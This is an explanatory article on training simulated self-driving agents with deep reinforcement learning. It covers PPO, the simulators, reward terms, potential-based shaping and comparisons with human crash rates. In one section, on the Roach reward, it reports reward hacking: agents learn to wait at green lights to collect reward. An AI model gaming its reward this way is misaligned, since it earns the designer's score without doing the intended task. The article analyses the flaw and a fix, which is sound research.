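# Training simulated self-driving agents by deep reinforcement learning to drive as well as people: rewards, episodes and the comparison with human drivers

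## Learning to drive by reward in a simulator

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for the outcome, and adjusts itself to make high scores more likely. In deep reinforcement learning, the program is a neural network. For driving, the network controls a simulated car, and the score typically rises as the car makes progress and falls when it hits something. Researchers do almost all of this training in simulators because an untrained network steers almost at random. The aim is an agent that drives as well as a person, or better. Choosing the scores is much of the difficulty, and deciding what "as well as a person" means is much of the rest.

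### States, actions and returns

A car driving a 1 km urban route at 10 m/s (36 km/h) finishes in 100 seconds. If it makes a decision every 0.1 seconds, the trip takes 1,000 decisions, or steps, and the car travels one metre in each.

At every step the simulator holds a *state*, a full description of the world at that moment. In *Waymax* (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023), a simulator built at the self-driving company Waymo, the state includes the position, heading, speed and size of every road user, the colours of the traffic lights, and the lane and road boundaries. The agent usually receives only part of the state, called its *observation*, and responds with an *action*. In the urban simulator *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017), an action is three numbers for steering, throttle and brake. The *policy* is the trained network that maps observations to actions. It usually gives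 each possible action a probability, and the program picks one at random according to those probabilities.

The agent receives a *reward* after each action. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an *episode*, which is one attempt from the starting position until something ends it. Dosovitskiy and colleagues ended an episode when the car reached its goal, hit an obstacle or ran out of time. If the reward is one point per metre, driving the 1 km route without crashing gives a return of 1,000, and a crash at step 400 loses the last 600 points.

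In practice later points count for less. The *discount factor*, written γ and set a little below 1, shrinks a reward for each step it lies in the future, so that the agent maximises

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, a common choice, a point 100 steps away counts for 0.37 and a point 300 steps away for 0.05. An endless road at one point per step would be worth 1/(1 − γ) = 100 points. On the example route the agent therefore looks about 100 steps ahead, which is 10 seconds or 100 metres, and the crash at step 400 loses it roughly 100 discounted points instead of 600. *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Fuchs, Song and colleagues, 2020) reports that discounting made the agent in this racing game favour short-term gains and weakened its incentive to brake.

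### How PPO improves a policy

One of the most popular training algorithms is proximal policy optimization, or PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced. It works in rounds. The current policy first drives in many copies of the simulator at once, until a buffer is full of recorded steps. Meanwhile a second network, the *critic*, learns to forecast the discounted return from each state. Comparing the outcome of an action with the forecast gives the action's *advantage*, in its simplest form

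A = r + γV(next state) − V(current state)

where V is the critic's forecast. Suppose that the car ahead has begun to brake, and the critic forecasts 80 points from here. The policy gives braking and holding speed a probability of 0.5 each. Braking earns 0.9 of a point and leads to a state worth 90, so its advantage is 0.9 + 0.99 × 90 − 80 = 10. Holding speed earns a full point but leads to a state worth only 70, for an advantage of −9.7. PPO changes the network's weights so that braking becomes more probable in situations like this one.

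The change has to stay small, because the buffer records only how the old policy drove. PPO therefore computes the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one, and maximises the average of

min(ratio × A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where "clip" holds the ratio between the two limits and ε is typically 0.1 or 0.2. With ε = 0.2, once braking has risen from 0.5 to 0.6 the formula offers nothing for raising it further in that round. Taking the minimum makes the estimate pessimistic, so a change in the wrong direction still counts in full. After a few passes over the data the program discards the buffer and sends the new policy out to drive.

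*DriveZero* (2026) trains its agent on about 52 billion simulated steps in about 21 hours, using 96 graphics processors (GPUs). Each GPU runs 2,048 simulated worlds for 110 steps, which yields 225,280 recorded steps. The program then passes over these steps four times, in 44 small updates. It runs this whole cycle 2,400 times.

The number of updates to make from each batch of data has to be tuned. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) retrained an earlier CARLA agent called Roach, which made 960 updates per batch at a very low learning rate. The retraining used settings developed for Atari games, with 16 updates per batch and a higher learning rate. Training time fell from 32 hours to 22, and the driving score rose from 22 to 33. This score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each infraction. Scores varied widely between training runs (±14 and ±10 points), so the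 reduction in training time is the more certain result.

### The alternative of copying people

*Behavioural cloning* needs no reward. It trains the policy on recordings of human drivers to predict what the human did at each moment, much as one would train a network to label photographs. But when the policy drives, a single mistake can bring it into situations that the human never met, where further mistakes are more likely (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010, *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*).

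Rare errors can do much more harm when a cloned policy cannot recover from them. Suppose the policy has a 0.0001 probability of making an error at each of the 1,000 steps of the example route. If it recovers at once, it drives badly for an average of 0.1 steps per trip. If it never recovers, each error spoils the rest of the trip, and the expected number of bad steps is about 0.0001 × 1,000²/2 = 50. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) uses the term "error compounding" for this growth with the square of the episode's length.

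This is a worst case, though, and on real roads a driver can often drift back to the middle of the lane. Many experiments have found compounding errors in cloned policies, and many have found that interactive methods do better. In the interactive method that Ross and colleagues proposed, for example, an expert labels the situations the learner gets into. But *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) points out that most of these comparisons did not isolate the effect of the training loss, the formula that measures the copying error, so part of the benefit may come from something other than the interaction.

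Reinforcement learning avoids the mismatch because the policy trains on the situations its own driving produces, including its mistakes, but this does not guarantee a better driver. In tests by Fu and colleagues, the best cloned policy collided in 4.6% of scenes and left the road in 1.1%. The better of their reinforcement learning policies, trained by an older method using only penalties for those two events, collided in 4.9% and left the road in 4.3%. They kept the designs simple and expected that both kinds of agent could improve a lot.

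### The simulators

Reinforcement learning needs far more driving than cloning does. Dosovitskiy and colleagues stopped training their CARLA agent at 10 million steps, about 12 days of continuous driving, because the simulator took so much computation to run. Researchers now often train agents with PPO for billions of steps. The simulator's speed limits what they can attempt, and that speed depends largely on whether it renders images.

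CARLA renders streets, weather and pedestrians as camera images. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) puts the ceiling for simulators of this type at tens of frames per second. Object-level simulators, such as nuPlan, Waymax and PufferDrive (an open-source simulator written for speed), keep only positions, speeds and road lines. These three take their scenes from real traffic. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, built nuPlan on 1,282 hours of driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Waymax and PufferDrive use Waymo's public recordings, cut into clips of about nine seconds. Gran Turismo Sport is a commercial PlayStation game with detailed car physics.

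The speeds below come from work by Jaeger, Fu and Fuchs and their colleagues, from *PufferDrive 2.0* (Cornelisse, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) and from *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026).

| Simulator | What it models | Speed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | 3D towns, camera images, weather, pedestrians | About 87 steps per second, learning included, on one GPU | Jaeger and colleagues |
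| nuPlan | 15-second scenes from recorded drives | About 1/9,000 of PufferDrive's step rate | Distelzweig and colleagues |
| Waymax | 9-second scenes from recorded drives | Over 1,000 scene steps per second, or over 5,000 with 16 scenes in parallel, learning excluded | Fu and colleagues |
| PufferDrive 2.0 | Recorded scenes and CARLA maps, flat and from above | About 300,000 agent steps per second, learning included, on one GPU | Cornelisse, Cheng and colleagues |
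| Gran Turismo Sport | Race tracks and car physics | About real time, with 80 cars on four consoles | Fuchs and colleagues |

At CARLA's rate a billion steps take 133 days. At PufferDrive's they take 56 minutes.

Such figures do not all count the same thing. A scene with 32 controlled cars produces 32 agent steps each time its clock advances once. Throughput also falls during training. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) reports over a million steps per second from PufferDrive alone, but about 46,000 when a modest GPU also trains the network. TerraZero, a newer object-level simulator, reaches 1.3 million agent steps per second on one server GPU. Simulators also trade content for speed. PufferDrive 2.0, for example, had no traffic lights or overpasses.

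An agent in an object-level simulator normally receives *privileged input*, which is the exact positions of vehicles and roads from the simulator instead of camera images. CARLA can supply the same data. Jaeger and colleagues, who use it, argue that a real car's perception system could estimate these quantities, though less accurately. There is also a technical reason to use privileged input, which is that rewards alone give too weak a training signal to teach a large vision network, according to Charraut, Tournaire and colleagues in *V-Max* (2025).

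Somebody also has to drive the other cars. In *log replay* each vehicle moves along the path that a real driver took, whatever the agent does, so a replayed car may run straight into the back of an agent that has slowed down. *Reactive traffic* responds. Its usual form is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a car-following formula:

acceleration = a[1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ is the speed its driver wants, s is the gap to the car in front, s* is the safe gap, and a and δ are constants. The car speeds up on an open road and brakes as the gap closes.

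The choice of traffic in training greatly affects how often an agent collides. Fu and colleagues trained one agent among IDM cars and another among replayed ones. The IDM-trained agent collided in 6.5% of scenes with IDM traffic and 25% with replayed traffic. The replay-trained agent collided in 4.9% and 8.7%, respectively. The researchers attribute the difference to IDM cars stopping for the agent, which leaves it little reason to learn to avoid collisions itself.

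### Four meanings of "as good as a human"

Most people would probably take "driving as well as people" to mean having no more crashes per kilometre than human drivers do. Part of the case for Gigaflow, a system trained on 1.6 billion simulated kilometres among copies of itself, rests on crash rates. Measuring them takes very long drives, and short test scenes are a poor substitute. When Fu and colleagues replayed recorded human drives in the Waymax simulator, it registered collisions in about 0.6% of scenes, which they attributed to noise in the recorded positions and vehicle outlines. Eight seconds of simulated driving at 10 m/s cover 80 metres, so that rate would mean a crash about every 13 km, far more often than people actually crash.

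Outscoring a replayed human drive on a benchmark is easier. nuPlan scores a drive from 0 to 100 on progress, safety margins, speed and comfort, and gives zero for serious failures such as collisions. When the other cars also replay their logs, Jaeger and colleagues report 93.5 for the recorded human trajectories and 91.3 for their own agent, CaRL. When the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) controls the other cars, CaRL scores 90.6 and the human recording 80.3. But the recording cannot react when an IDM car appears where no car had been, so CaRL's ten-point lead there does not show that it drives better than a person who can see the traffic.

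Racing agents are judged by their lap times. Fuchs and colleagues' agent beat the best times of more than 50,000 Gran Turismo Sport players, on tracks with no pedestrians or crossing traffic.

The remaining meaning of driving "as well as people" is driving like them, or at least in a way that fits in with them. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, warn that an agent rewarded only for arriving safely may learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. This may cause no crashes if all the other cars are copies of the agent. Researchers test whether an agent fits in by placing it among replayed human drivers. They test how closely it resembles human drivers with a *realism score*, which measures how likely recorded human behaviour is under the behaviour the policy generates.

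A policy can pass one of these tests and fail another. Distelzweig and colleagues trained a PPO policy for 100 billion steps among copies of itself, with a simple reward for reaching the goal without crashing or leaving the road. It caused almost no collisions among its copies but roughly ten times as many in IDM traffic, where further training brought no steady improvement. In crowded, interactive scenes with IDM traffic it scored 47 out of 100, while PDM-Closed, a strong rule-based planner, scored 24. On nuPlan's mostly routine scenes the planner did better, scoring 92 against 67 for a PPO policy trained on nuPlan's maps. In the crowded scenes, the first policy's realism score was 0.64, compared with 0.67 for plain IDM cars and 0.80 for the recorded human drivers.

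## Choosing the reward terms and shaping them safely

Most driving rewards are weighted sums of terms, each of which rewards or penalizes one aspect of the agent's driving. The choice of terms affects how fast the agent learns and can also change what it learns, sometimes in ways its designers did not foresee.

### The usual terms

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving*, use a typical reward. Their agent drives on multi-lane roads in a simulator called MetaDrive, and at each step it receives

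R = 1.0 × (metres advanced) + 0.1 × (speed ÷ 80 km/h) − 1.0 × (distance from lane centre ÷ lane width) + R_end

R_end is zero until the episode ends, when it becomes −40 if the car crashed or left the road, or a positive bonus if the car completed the route. The distance and speed terms count only while the car drives in the right direction.

On the 1 km example route, a car travelling at 10 m/s in the middle of its lane earns 1 point per step for distance and 0.045 for speed. Driving half a metre off centre in a 3.5-metre lane reduces the reward by 0.14 points per step. The speed term is a second progress term, because speed multiplied by time is distance. It adds about 45 points over the whole route whether the trip takes 100 seconds or 200, and only the discount factor makes the faster trip worth more.

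Reward weights differ a lot between projects. *A Safety-Oriented Self-Learning Algorithm for Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the agent 1.5 points per metre, up to 0.5 for speed and 10 for arrival, with no term for lane position. It deducts only 5 points for a crash, which the car gains by driving about 3 metres. A separate optimiser also helps prevent crashes by turning the network's output into a path that satisfies safety constraints.

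*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) lists the reward terms in about 100 papers that use the CARLA simulator. The table below gives the number of papers it lists for each term, with an example formula. Several formulas come from Roach, the CARLA agent that Zhang, Liniger and colleagues introduced in *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach* (2021).

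| Term | Example of a formula | Formula from | CARLA papers, of about 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | −1 − speed in m/s | Zhang and colleagues | 72 |
| Speed | 1 − \|speed − target speed\| ÷ maximum speed | Zhang and colleagues | 59 |
| Lane-centre offset | −0.5 per metre from the centre line | Zhang and colleagues | 38 |
| Heading | −1 per radian between car and lane | Zhang and colleagues | 31 |
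| Arrival | +10 at the goal | Yang and colleagues | 26 |
| Comfort (steering) | −0.1 if the steering changes by more than 0.01 | Zhang and colleagues | 21 |
| Progress | +1 per metre along the lane | Li and colleagues | 14 |
| Off-road event | −40 | Li and colleagues | 9 |
| Traffic rules | −1 − speed in m/s for running a red light or stop sign | Zhang and colleagues | 7 |
| Lane departure | A penalty for crossing a lane line | Delavari and colleagues | 5 |

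Comfort terms mostly concern steering. Only four of the papers penalise jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, although passengers feel it directly.

The terms serve two purposes. Progress, arrival, crashes and broken traffic rules are outcomes that people care about, and the terms that measure them make up the *true reward*. Terms that a designer adds only to speed up learning, such as the heading term, make up the *shaping reward*. An untrained agent rarely arrives anywhere, so a reward for arrival alone gives it almost nothing to learn from, whereas the heading term provides a signal at every step. Lane-centre offset can belong to either reward, depending on whether the designer wants the car in the middle of the lane or just wants it to find the road.

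### How a shaping term changes the best policy

Suppose a van has stopped in the lane ahead, and the reward includes a penalty of 0.1 points per metre of lane offset per step. If the car moves 2 metres to the side for 30 steps to pass the van, it loses 0.1 × 2 × 30 = 6 points. If progress earns one point per metre, passing is still well worth it, because a car that waits behind the van earns nothing.

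The penalty changes how closely the car passes the van. Moving over by 1.5 metres instead of 2 saves 1.5 points, while a crash loses about 100 discounted points of future progress on this route. The closer pass therefore has the higher return as long as it raises the chance of hitting the van by less than about 1.5 percentage points, a trade no sensible designer would choose on purpose.

A heavier weight makes it hard for the agent to learn to pass at all. At 0.5 points per metre per step, the penalty for passing the van cancels everything the car earns over those 30 metres. The agent then has to discover by trial and error that it can earn rewards beyond the van. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a similar problem. Rewarding the car for staying near the centre line helps it learn quickly to keep to the road, but combined with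 safety terms, this reward can leave the car following slow traffic indefinitely.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of shaping that avoids this problem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which is higher for more promising states. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

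F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Moving to a better state earns points and moving back loses them. To see why this can't change which policy is best, add up the extra rewards over an episode of three steps, discounting each in the usual way:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of the states in between cancel, or telescope, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. An episode of any number of steps T therefore leaves γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

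The designer also sets the potential of every terminal state, such as a crash or an arrival, to zero. The discounted shaping rewards then sum to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the car started. Shaping therefore adds the same amount to every policy's return, so a policy that was best without it is still best. An episode that runs out of time leaves a remainder, but with γ = 0.99 this is negligible after 1,000 steps.

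The proof holds however poor the potential is, so potentials can safely come from an unreliable source. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) takes them from an AI model that interprets images. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other form of added reward, apart from rescaling the whole reward, can make an inferior policy earn the most reward unless the designer knows more about the environment.

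In the van example, let the potential be minus the lane offset in metres, and suppose for simplicity that the car moves across in a single step. With γ = 0.99, moving out by 2 metres gives a shaping reward of −1.98. Each of the next 29 steps beside the van gives 0.02, and moving back to the centre gives 2. Discounted to the moment the car pulled out, these rewards sum to zero. The sum is also zero for a car that moves over by 1.5 metres, so the incentive to squeeze past the van disappears.

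Potential-based shaping gives the car no lasting incentive to drive in the middle of the lane. A car that starts in the centre, then drives half a metre to the left for the rest of the trip, receives the same shaping total as a car that never leaves the centre. If lane position matters in itself, a term for it belongs in the true reward, where it will affect the best policy.

### Does it speed up learning?

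Potential-based shaping guarantees that the best policy stays the same, but not that the agent will find it sooner. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested this with PPO in a 9 × 9 grid world. The agent had to cross the grid through the single gap in a wall or a line of lava, and it could see only a 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 patch of cells. The researchers compared a potential based on straight-line distance to the goal with one based on the shortest open path.

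In the lava world, the shortest-path potential clearly sped up learning. The straight-line potential gave no clear benefit and more than doubled the number of deaths early in training. One reason is that terminal states must have zero potential, while these potentials are negative everywhere else. Entering any terminal state, including lava, therefore gives an immediate shaping reward. Halfway to the goal, a step into the lava gives about 0.5 points, while the best step towards the goal gives about 0.12. Over a whole episode these differences cancel out and dying is never the best choice, but an agent early in training has not yet learned what it loses by dying.

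The same would happen beside the van. A car 2 metres off centre has a potential of −2, so crashing there earns it 2 points of shaping reward. It lost almost that much when it pulled out, but that was many steps earlier.

Even with the better potential, agents with the smaller view went round in loops in some wall-world runs and never learned the task. Adding a constant to all non-terminal potentials did not fix this. Such a shift leaves the best policy essentially unchanged but can affect learning speed, as Müller and Kudenko show for grid worlds and two standard control tasks in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

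Khabibullaev and Dandekar also ran 20 trainings with an ordinary bonus, which rewarded the agent for approaching the goal but did not penalize it for moving away. The agent learned the task in none of them. Under this bonus, stepping back and forth between two cells forever earns about 2 discounted points, while reaching the goal earns at most 1. Potential-based shaping prevents the agent from gaining reward this way. Single steps of a loop may still earn a positive bonus, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, but the discounted total cannot grow with each lap.

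These results come from toy problems, and a car on a road has a much better map than an agent in a maze. Still, they suggest measuring a driving agent's progress along its route rather than by straight-line distance to the destination, because a destination just across a river may be a long drive away.

### The Roach reward and the green light

The speed, offset and heading terms in the table above are not potential-based. They add a reward or penalty at every step for as long as a condition lasts. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated bonuses of this kind can favour longer episodes or make it more rewarding to delay finishing.

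Roach is a good example, because its reward was influential and because other researchers have studied where it goes wrong. At each step its agent receives

r = (1 − |v − v_target| ÷ 6) − 0.5 × offset − heading error − steering penalty + r_end

Speeds are in metres per second, the offset in metres and the heading error in radians. The final term, r_end, is −1 for straying from the route or standing still too long, and −1 − v for a collision or for running a red light or stop sign. The target speed is 6 m/s on a clear road. When a rule-based detector finds an obstacle ahead, the target falls in proportion to the distance, down to zero.

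With the speed term, the agent loses reward as soon as it drives faster than the target, so it can learn to brake without first hitting a car. Zhang and colleagues report that the term helped training substantially, but that the agent also picked up the detector's mistakes. On motorways it slowed down for vehicles in neighbouring lanes, which the detector had counted as obstacles. It also tended to collide after right turns, because the detector covered only a sector of about 40 degrees and missed vehicles and pedestrians on the right. They suggested using a better detector or building the speed term without one.

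Jaeger and colleagues, who retrained Roach on a newer version of CARLA, found that the agent sometimes learned to wait at green lights. At a red light the target speed is zero, so a stationary car earns the full speed reward of one point per step. When the light turns green, the target rises to 6 m/s and the stationary car earns nothing. But lights in CARLA are often red for a long time and green only briefly, so the car can wait through the green phase and earn the full reward again when the light turns red.

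A rough calculation shows why staying put can earn a beginner more reward than driving. Suppose the light has just turned green and stays green for 10 seconds, then red for 30. A car that stays put earns nothing for 100 steps, then one point per step for 300 steps, and the cycle repeats. With γ = 0.99, its discounted total is about 35 points. Driving on at the target speed earns one point per step from the start, for a discounted total of 100 if the driver never crashes. For a beginner with a 2% chance of crashing at each step, the total is only about 34. Roach's episodes end after 90 seconds without movement, but a penalty hundreds of steps away has almost no weight after discounting.

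This is a case of *reward hacking*, earning reward in a way the designer did not intend. As the agent crashes less, driving on becomes the better option, and in many of the training runs it eventually stopped waiting at green lights. One fully trained agent still showed traces of the habit, slowing from 4 m/s to 3 m/s as it approached a green light, then speeding up to 5 m/s after passing it. Jaeger and colleagues presume that slowing down improved its chances of catching the next red.

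### Paying only for the route

CaRL, the agent that Jaeger and colleagues built in response, has a single source of reward, which is the percentage of the route that the car completes. At each step it receives

r = RC × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

RC is the percentage of the route completed in that step. The factors p₁, p₂ and so on lie between 0 and 1, and they shrink the reward while the car does something undesirable but sometimes necessary:

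- Driving on the pavement or in an oncoming lane reduces the reward to zero.
- Between junctions, the reward falls steadily from its full value at the lane centre to zero at the lane marking.
- Speeding reduces it steadily, to zero at 8 km/h over the limit.
- Coming within about a second of a collision, if everyone were to keep their speed, halves it for the next 500 steps.
- Exceeding limits on acceleration, jerk and turning reduces it by up to half, also for 500 steps.

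The episode ends when the car commits a serious violation, so it cannot complete the rest of the route. Serious violations include colliding, driving off the road, running a red light or stop sign, straying more than 30 metres from the route, and standing still for over 90 seconds. Only collisions and running red lights also incur a final deduction of one point, T.

On the example route, each metre is worth 0.1 points and the whole trip 100. Passing the van in the oncoming lane earns nothing for 30 metres, so the car loses 3 points. This is a larger penalty relative to progress than the additive one of 0.1 per metre of offset, which took away as much as 6 metres of progress earned. But a factor can only take away what the car would have earned by moving, so apart from the one-point deduction, driving badly never earns less than standing still. One near miss early in the trip loses the car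 much more, 25 points, because it halves the reward for 500 steps.

This reward also closes the loophole at the green light, because a stationary car gets no reward, whatever the colour of the light, and the total reward cannot exceed 100 points. It includes no rule-based judgement of how fast the car should be going at each moment. Completing the route without an infraction gives both the highest possible reward and the highest possible benchmark score, so training and testing have the same goal.

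CaRL's reward still has five kinds of reduction and six ways to end an episode. One of the reductions concerns lane position, which caused trouble in the van example. Jaeger and colleagues included it deliberately, because without it the agent still learned to drive but ignored the lanes and used whatever road surface there was. They moved lane-keeping from the shaping reward to the true reward.

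### Roach against CaRL

Earlier researchers had found that simple rewards gave too little guidance once there was traffic, and Jaeger and colleagues found the same at first. They trained agents with each reward for 10 million steps and tested them on 36 CARLA routes of 1 to 2 km, each with 5 to 21 dangerous situations. The outcome depended on the *mini-batch size*, the number of recorded steps that PPO averages over for each small update of the network. The table shows driving scores out of 100, averaged over five training runs, with the spread between runs.

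| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 steps | Mini-batch of 1,024 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

With small batches, the detailed Roach reward gave better results than the simple one. With larger batches, training with the Roach reward failed almost completely, while results with the simple reward improved by 17 points. The best results for the two rewards differ by only 4 points, which is within the spread of the Roach runs. The table therefore shows that the Roach reward did not work with larger batches, but not that a simple reward produces a much better driver at this scale.

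The Roach agent failed by standing still on many routes. A stationary car in the middle of its lane, pointing straight ahead, incurs no penalty for offset or heading and only misses the speed reward. If it starts to move before it can steer, it risks all the penalties at once. It is stuck at a *local optimum*, where every small change in behaviour makes things worse although a large change would make them better. By the end of training the agent had begun to accelerate but could not yet steer. Jaeger and colleagues suggest, but did not separately test, that averaging over more steps smooths the updates and so makes training more likely to get stuck.

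Batch size determines how much data a researcher can use. The quickest way to gather more driving data is to run more simulators in parallel, which produces larger batches. Jaeger and colleagues increased training from 10 million steps to 300 million and mini-batches from 1,024 to 16,384, and CaRL's score rose from 31 to 64. The larger run used 128 simulated environments and eight GPUs for a week.

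The starting point of 31 is lower than the 38 in the table mainly because the agent's view had changed. It now saw 78 metres ahead instead of 30, and it no longer saw the planned route outside junctions. After 10 million training steps, these changes had made it worse at following the route, although it hit other vehicles less often. The extra training reversed much of this decline.

On the same routes, the original Roach training recipe scored 22. The 42-point difference reflects all of CaRL's changes together, including 30 times as much data, a wider view and changes to the network, as well as the reward. The argument for CaRL's reward is that it made training on this scale possible.

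Even so, CaRL did not beat PDM-Lite, a planner that follows hand-written rules and scored 73. PDM-Lite completed every route, while CaRL covered 82% of the distance. PDM-Lite has the unusual advantage of reading from the simulator which type of dangerous situation is coming, and it applies rules written for that type. No existing perception system could supply this information. PDM-Lite also drives slowly, averaging 12.5 km/h to CaRL's 16.4, which may help it avoid collisions. PlanT, an agent that learned by imitating PDM-Lite, scored 62, so reinforcement learning and imitation performed about equally well on this benchmark.

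### Many terms or one

The main argument for many detailed reward terms is that they give the agent feedback at each step on what it did well or badly, so it needs less experience to work out which action led to which result. The Roach reward was the better choice with mini-batches of 256 and 10 million steps, and many researchers have a single GPU and a slow simulator. For them, it is probably most practical to accept some extra terms, put them in potential-based form where possible, and watch the trained agent for odd habits.

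The argument for using a single reward term is that each extra term encodes its designer's opinion about how to drive, which the agent learns along with the task. If that opinion comes from a simple set of rules, the agent has little reason to drive better than a car that follows those rules. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* repeats earlier advice to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them", but concedes that shaping works well enough in practice to remain in use.

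Extra terms may not even achieve their purpose. Charraut and colleagues compared three additive rewards on replayed real traffic. The first penalised only collisions, off-road events and red-light violations. The second added a small bonus for each step with progress and a penalty for leaving the route. The third added bonuses for comfort and speed, and a penalty for speeding.

| Reward | Scenes with a collision | Progress (the recorded driver scores about 97) | Comfort score |
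|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties only | 2.2% | 79 | 57 |
| With progress | 1.8% | 165 | 50 |
| With progress, speed and comfort | 2.5% | 200 | 35 |

Adding a progress term helped a great deal. Adding the last group of terms made the car faster but increased collisions, and the reward function that explicitly rewarded comfort produced the least comfortable driving. Charraut and colleagues think that comfort was hard to learn and that the incentive to drive fast outweighed it. The differences in collisions are small and are based on three training runs per reward function, but the drop in comfort is far larger than the variation between runs.

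An agent that receives only penalties, as in the first row, still has a reason to move in replayed traffic, because stopping risks a collision from behind. Jaeger and colleagues note that in traffic that brakes for the agent, the best policy under such a reward would be to stay parked.

Additive terms can also work well when the car starts out moving. For the nuPlan simulator, Jaeger and colleagues trained a second version of CaRL that added up separate rewards for progress, safe distance, speed and comfort, in the same proportions as nuPlan's own scoring. With twice as much training, it scored about 2.5 points higher than the version that multiplied them. But cars in nuPlan start at the speed of the recorded driver. In CARLA, where cars start from rest, this kind of reward brought back the problem of agents not driving, and Jaeger and colleagues do not recommend it in general.

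It is uncertain how far CaRL's result extends. Jaeger and colleagues tried only PPO, which adds up rewards over many steps and so may cope unusually well with a reward that gives little guidance. They expect that algorithms that learn mainly from one step to the next, such as soft actor-critic, could have more difficulty. Charraut and colleagues' best reward for soft actor-critic was fairly simple, but it was additive and included direct penalties for each violation. CaRL also drove at no more than 80 km/h and met only seven types of dangerous situation, all of which it had trained on. It often missed motorway exits, and cars that had run a red light often hit it from behind.

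## Setting the crash penalty against human crash rates

CaRL's reward deducts 1 point for a collision and gives 100 for completing a route. Li and colleagues' reward deducts 40 points for a collision and gives about 1,000 per kilometre. Whether such penalties are large enough depends on what crash rate is acceptable, and the obvious standard is the human crash rate.

### How often people crash

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced Gigaflow, cites human crash rates of one police-reported crash per 829,000 km across the United States and one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco. It compares these rates with the 3 million km that Gigaflow's simulated cars average between incidents.

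The national figure comes from Stewart (2023). *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2021* gives 6.10 million police-reported crashes and 3,140 billion vehicle miles. The latest figures, from the US road safety agency NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), work out to one crash per 858,000 km.

Both figures divide the distance that all vehicles travelled by the number of crashes, but most crashes involve more than one vehicle. The National Safety Council, an American non-profit, lists 10.9 million vehicles in the 6.18 million police-reported crashes of 2024. Each vehicle therefore had one such crash per 484,000 km on average, which is the fairer comparison for a single simulated car. Many crashes also go unreported, and adding the council's estimate of these lowers the distance to 228,000 km.

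The San Francisco figure comes from instrumented cars. In *Groundbreaking new approach to generating human-driver benchmarks* (2023), the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI) explains that national data can't yield a crash rate for dense city streets because they record where crashes happen but not where people drive their miles. UMTRI and its partners instead followed ride-hail drivers over 5.6 million miles between 2016 and 2018, leaving out certain faster roads. Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* reports one crash per 15,414 miles, including minor contacts. Crashes with a meaningful risk of injury happened once per 85,027 miles, an estimate based on 66 crashes. Cruise was testing driverless taxis in the city, so it stood to benefit from a high human crash rate, and it also developed the statistical model that corrected for missed crashes.

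San Francisco accounts for only part of the 33-fold gap between the two quoted figures. Counting vehicles instead of crashes explains a factor of about 1.8, and unreported crashes a factor of about 2. The remaining factor of 9 comes from both the city's streets and minor collisions that the national estimates probably miss.

Crash rates also vary widely between drivers. According to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Rates of Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries, and Deaths* (2017), drivers aged 16–17 had 1,432 police-reported crashes per 100 million miles, against 241 for those aged 60–69. Alcohol has an even larger effect. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier research that found a 37-fold increase in risk for drivers at or above 0.08% blood alcohol. Applied to the rate for 16–17-year-olds, that increase gives roughly one crash per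 3,000 km. According to NHTSA, crashes with an alcohol-impaired driver or motorcyclist accounted for 30% of US road deaths in 2024, so an agent that only matches the average is doing worse than a sober, experienced driver.

| Event | Drivers | Kilometres per event | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crash | All US, 2021 | 829,000 | Stewart |
| Police-reported crash | All US, 2024 | 858,000 | NHTSA |
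| One vehicle's involvement in a police-reported crash | All US, 2024 | 484,000 | National Safety Council |
| One vehicle's involvement in any crash, reported or not | All US, 2024 | 228,000 | National Safety Council |
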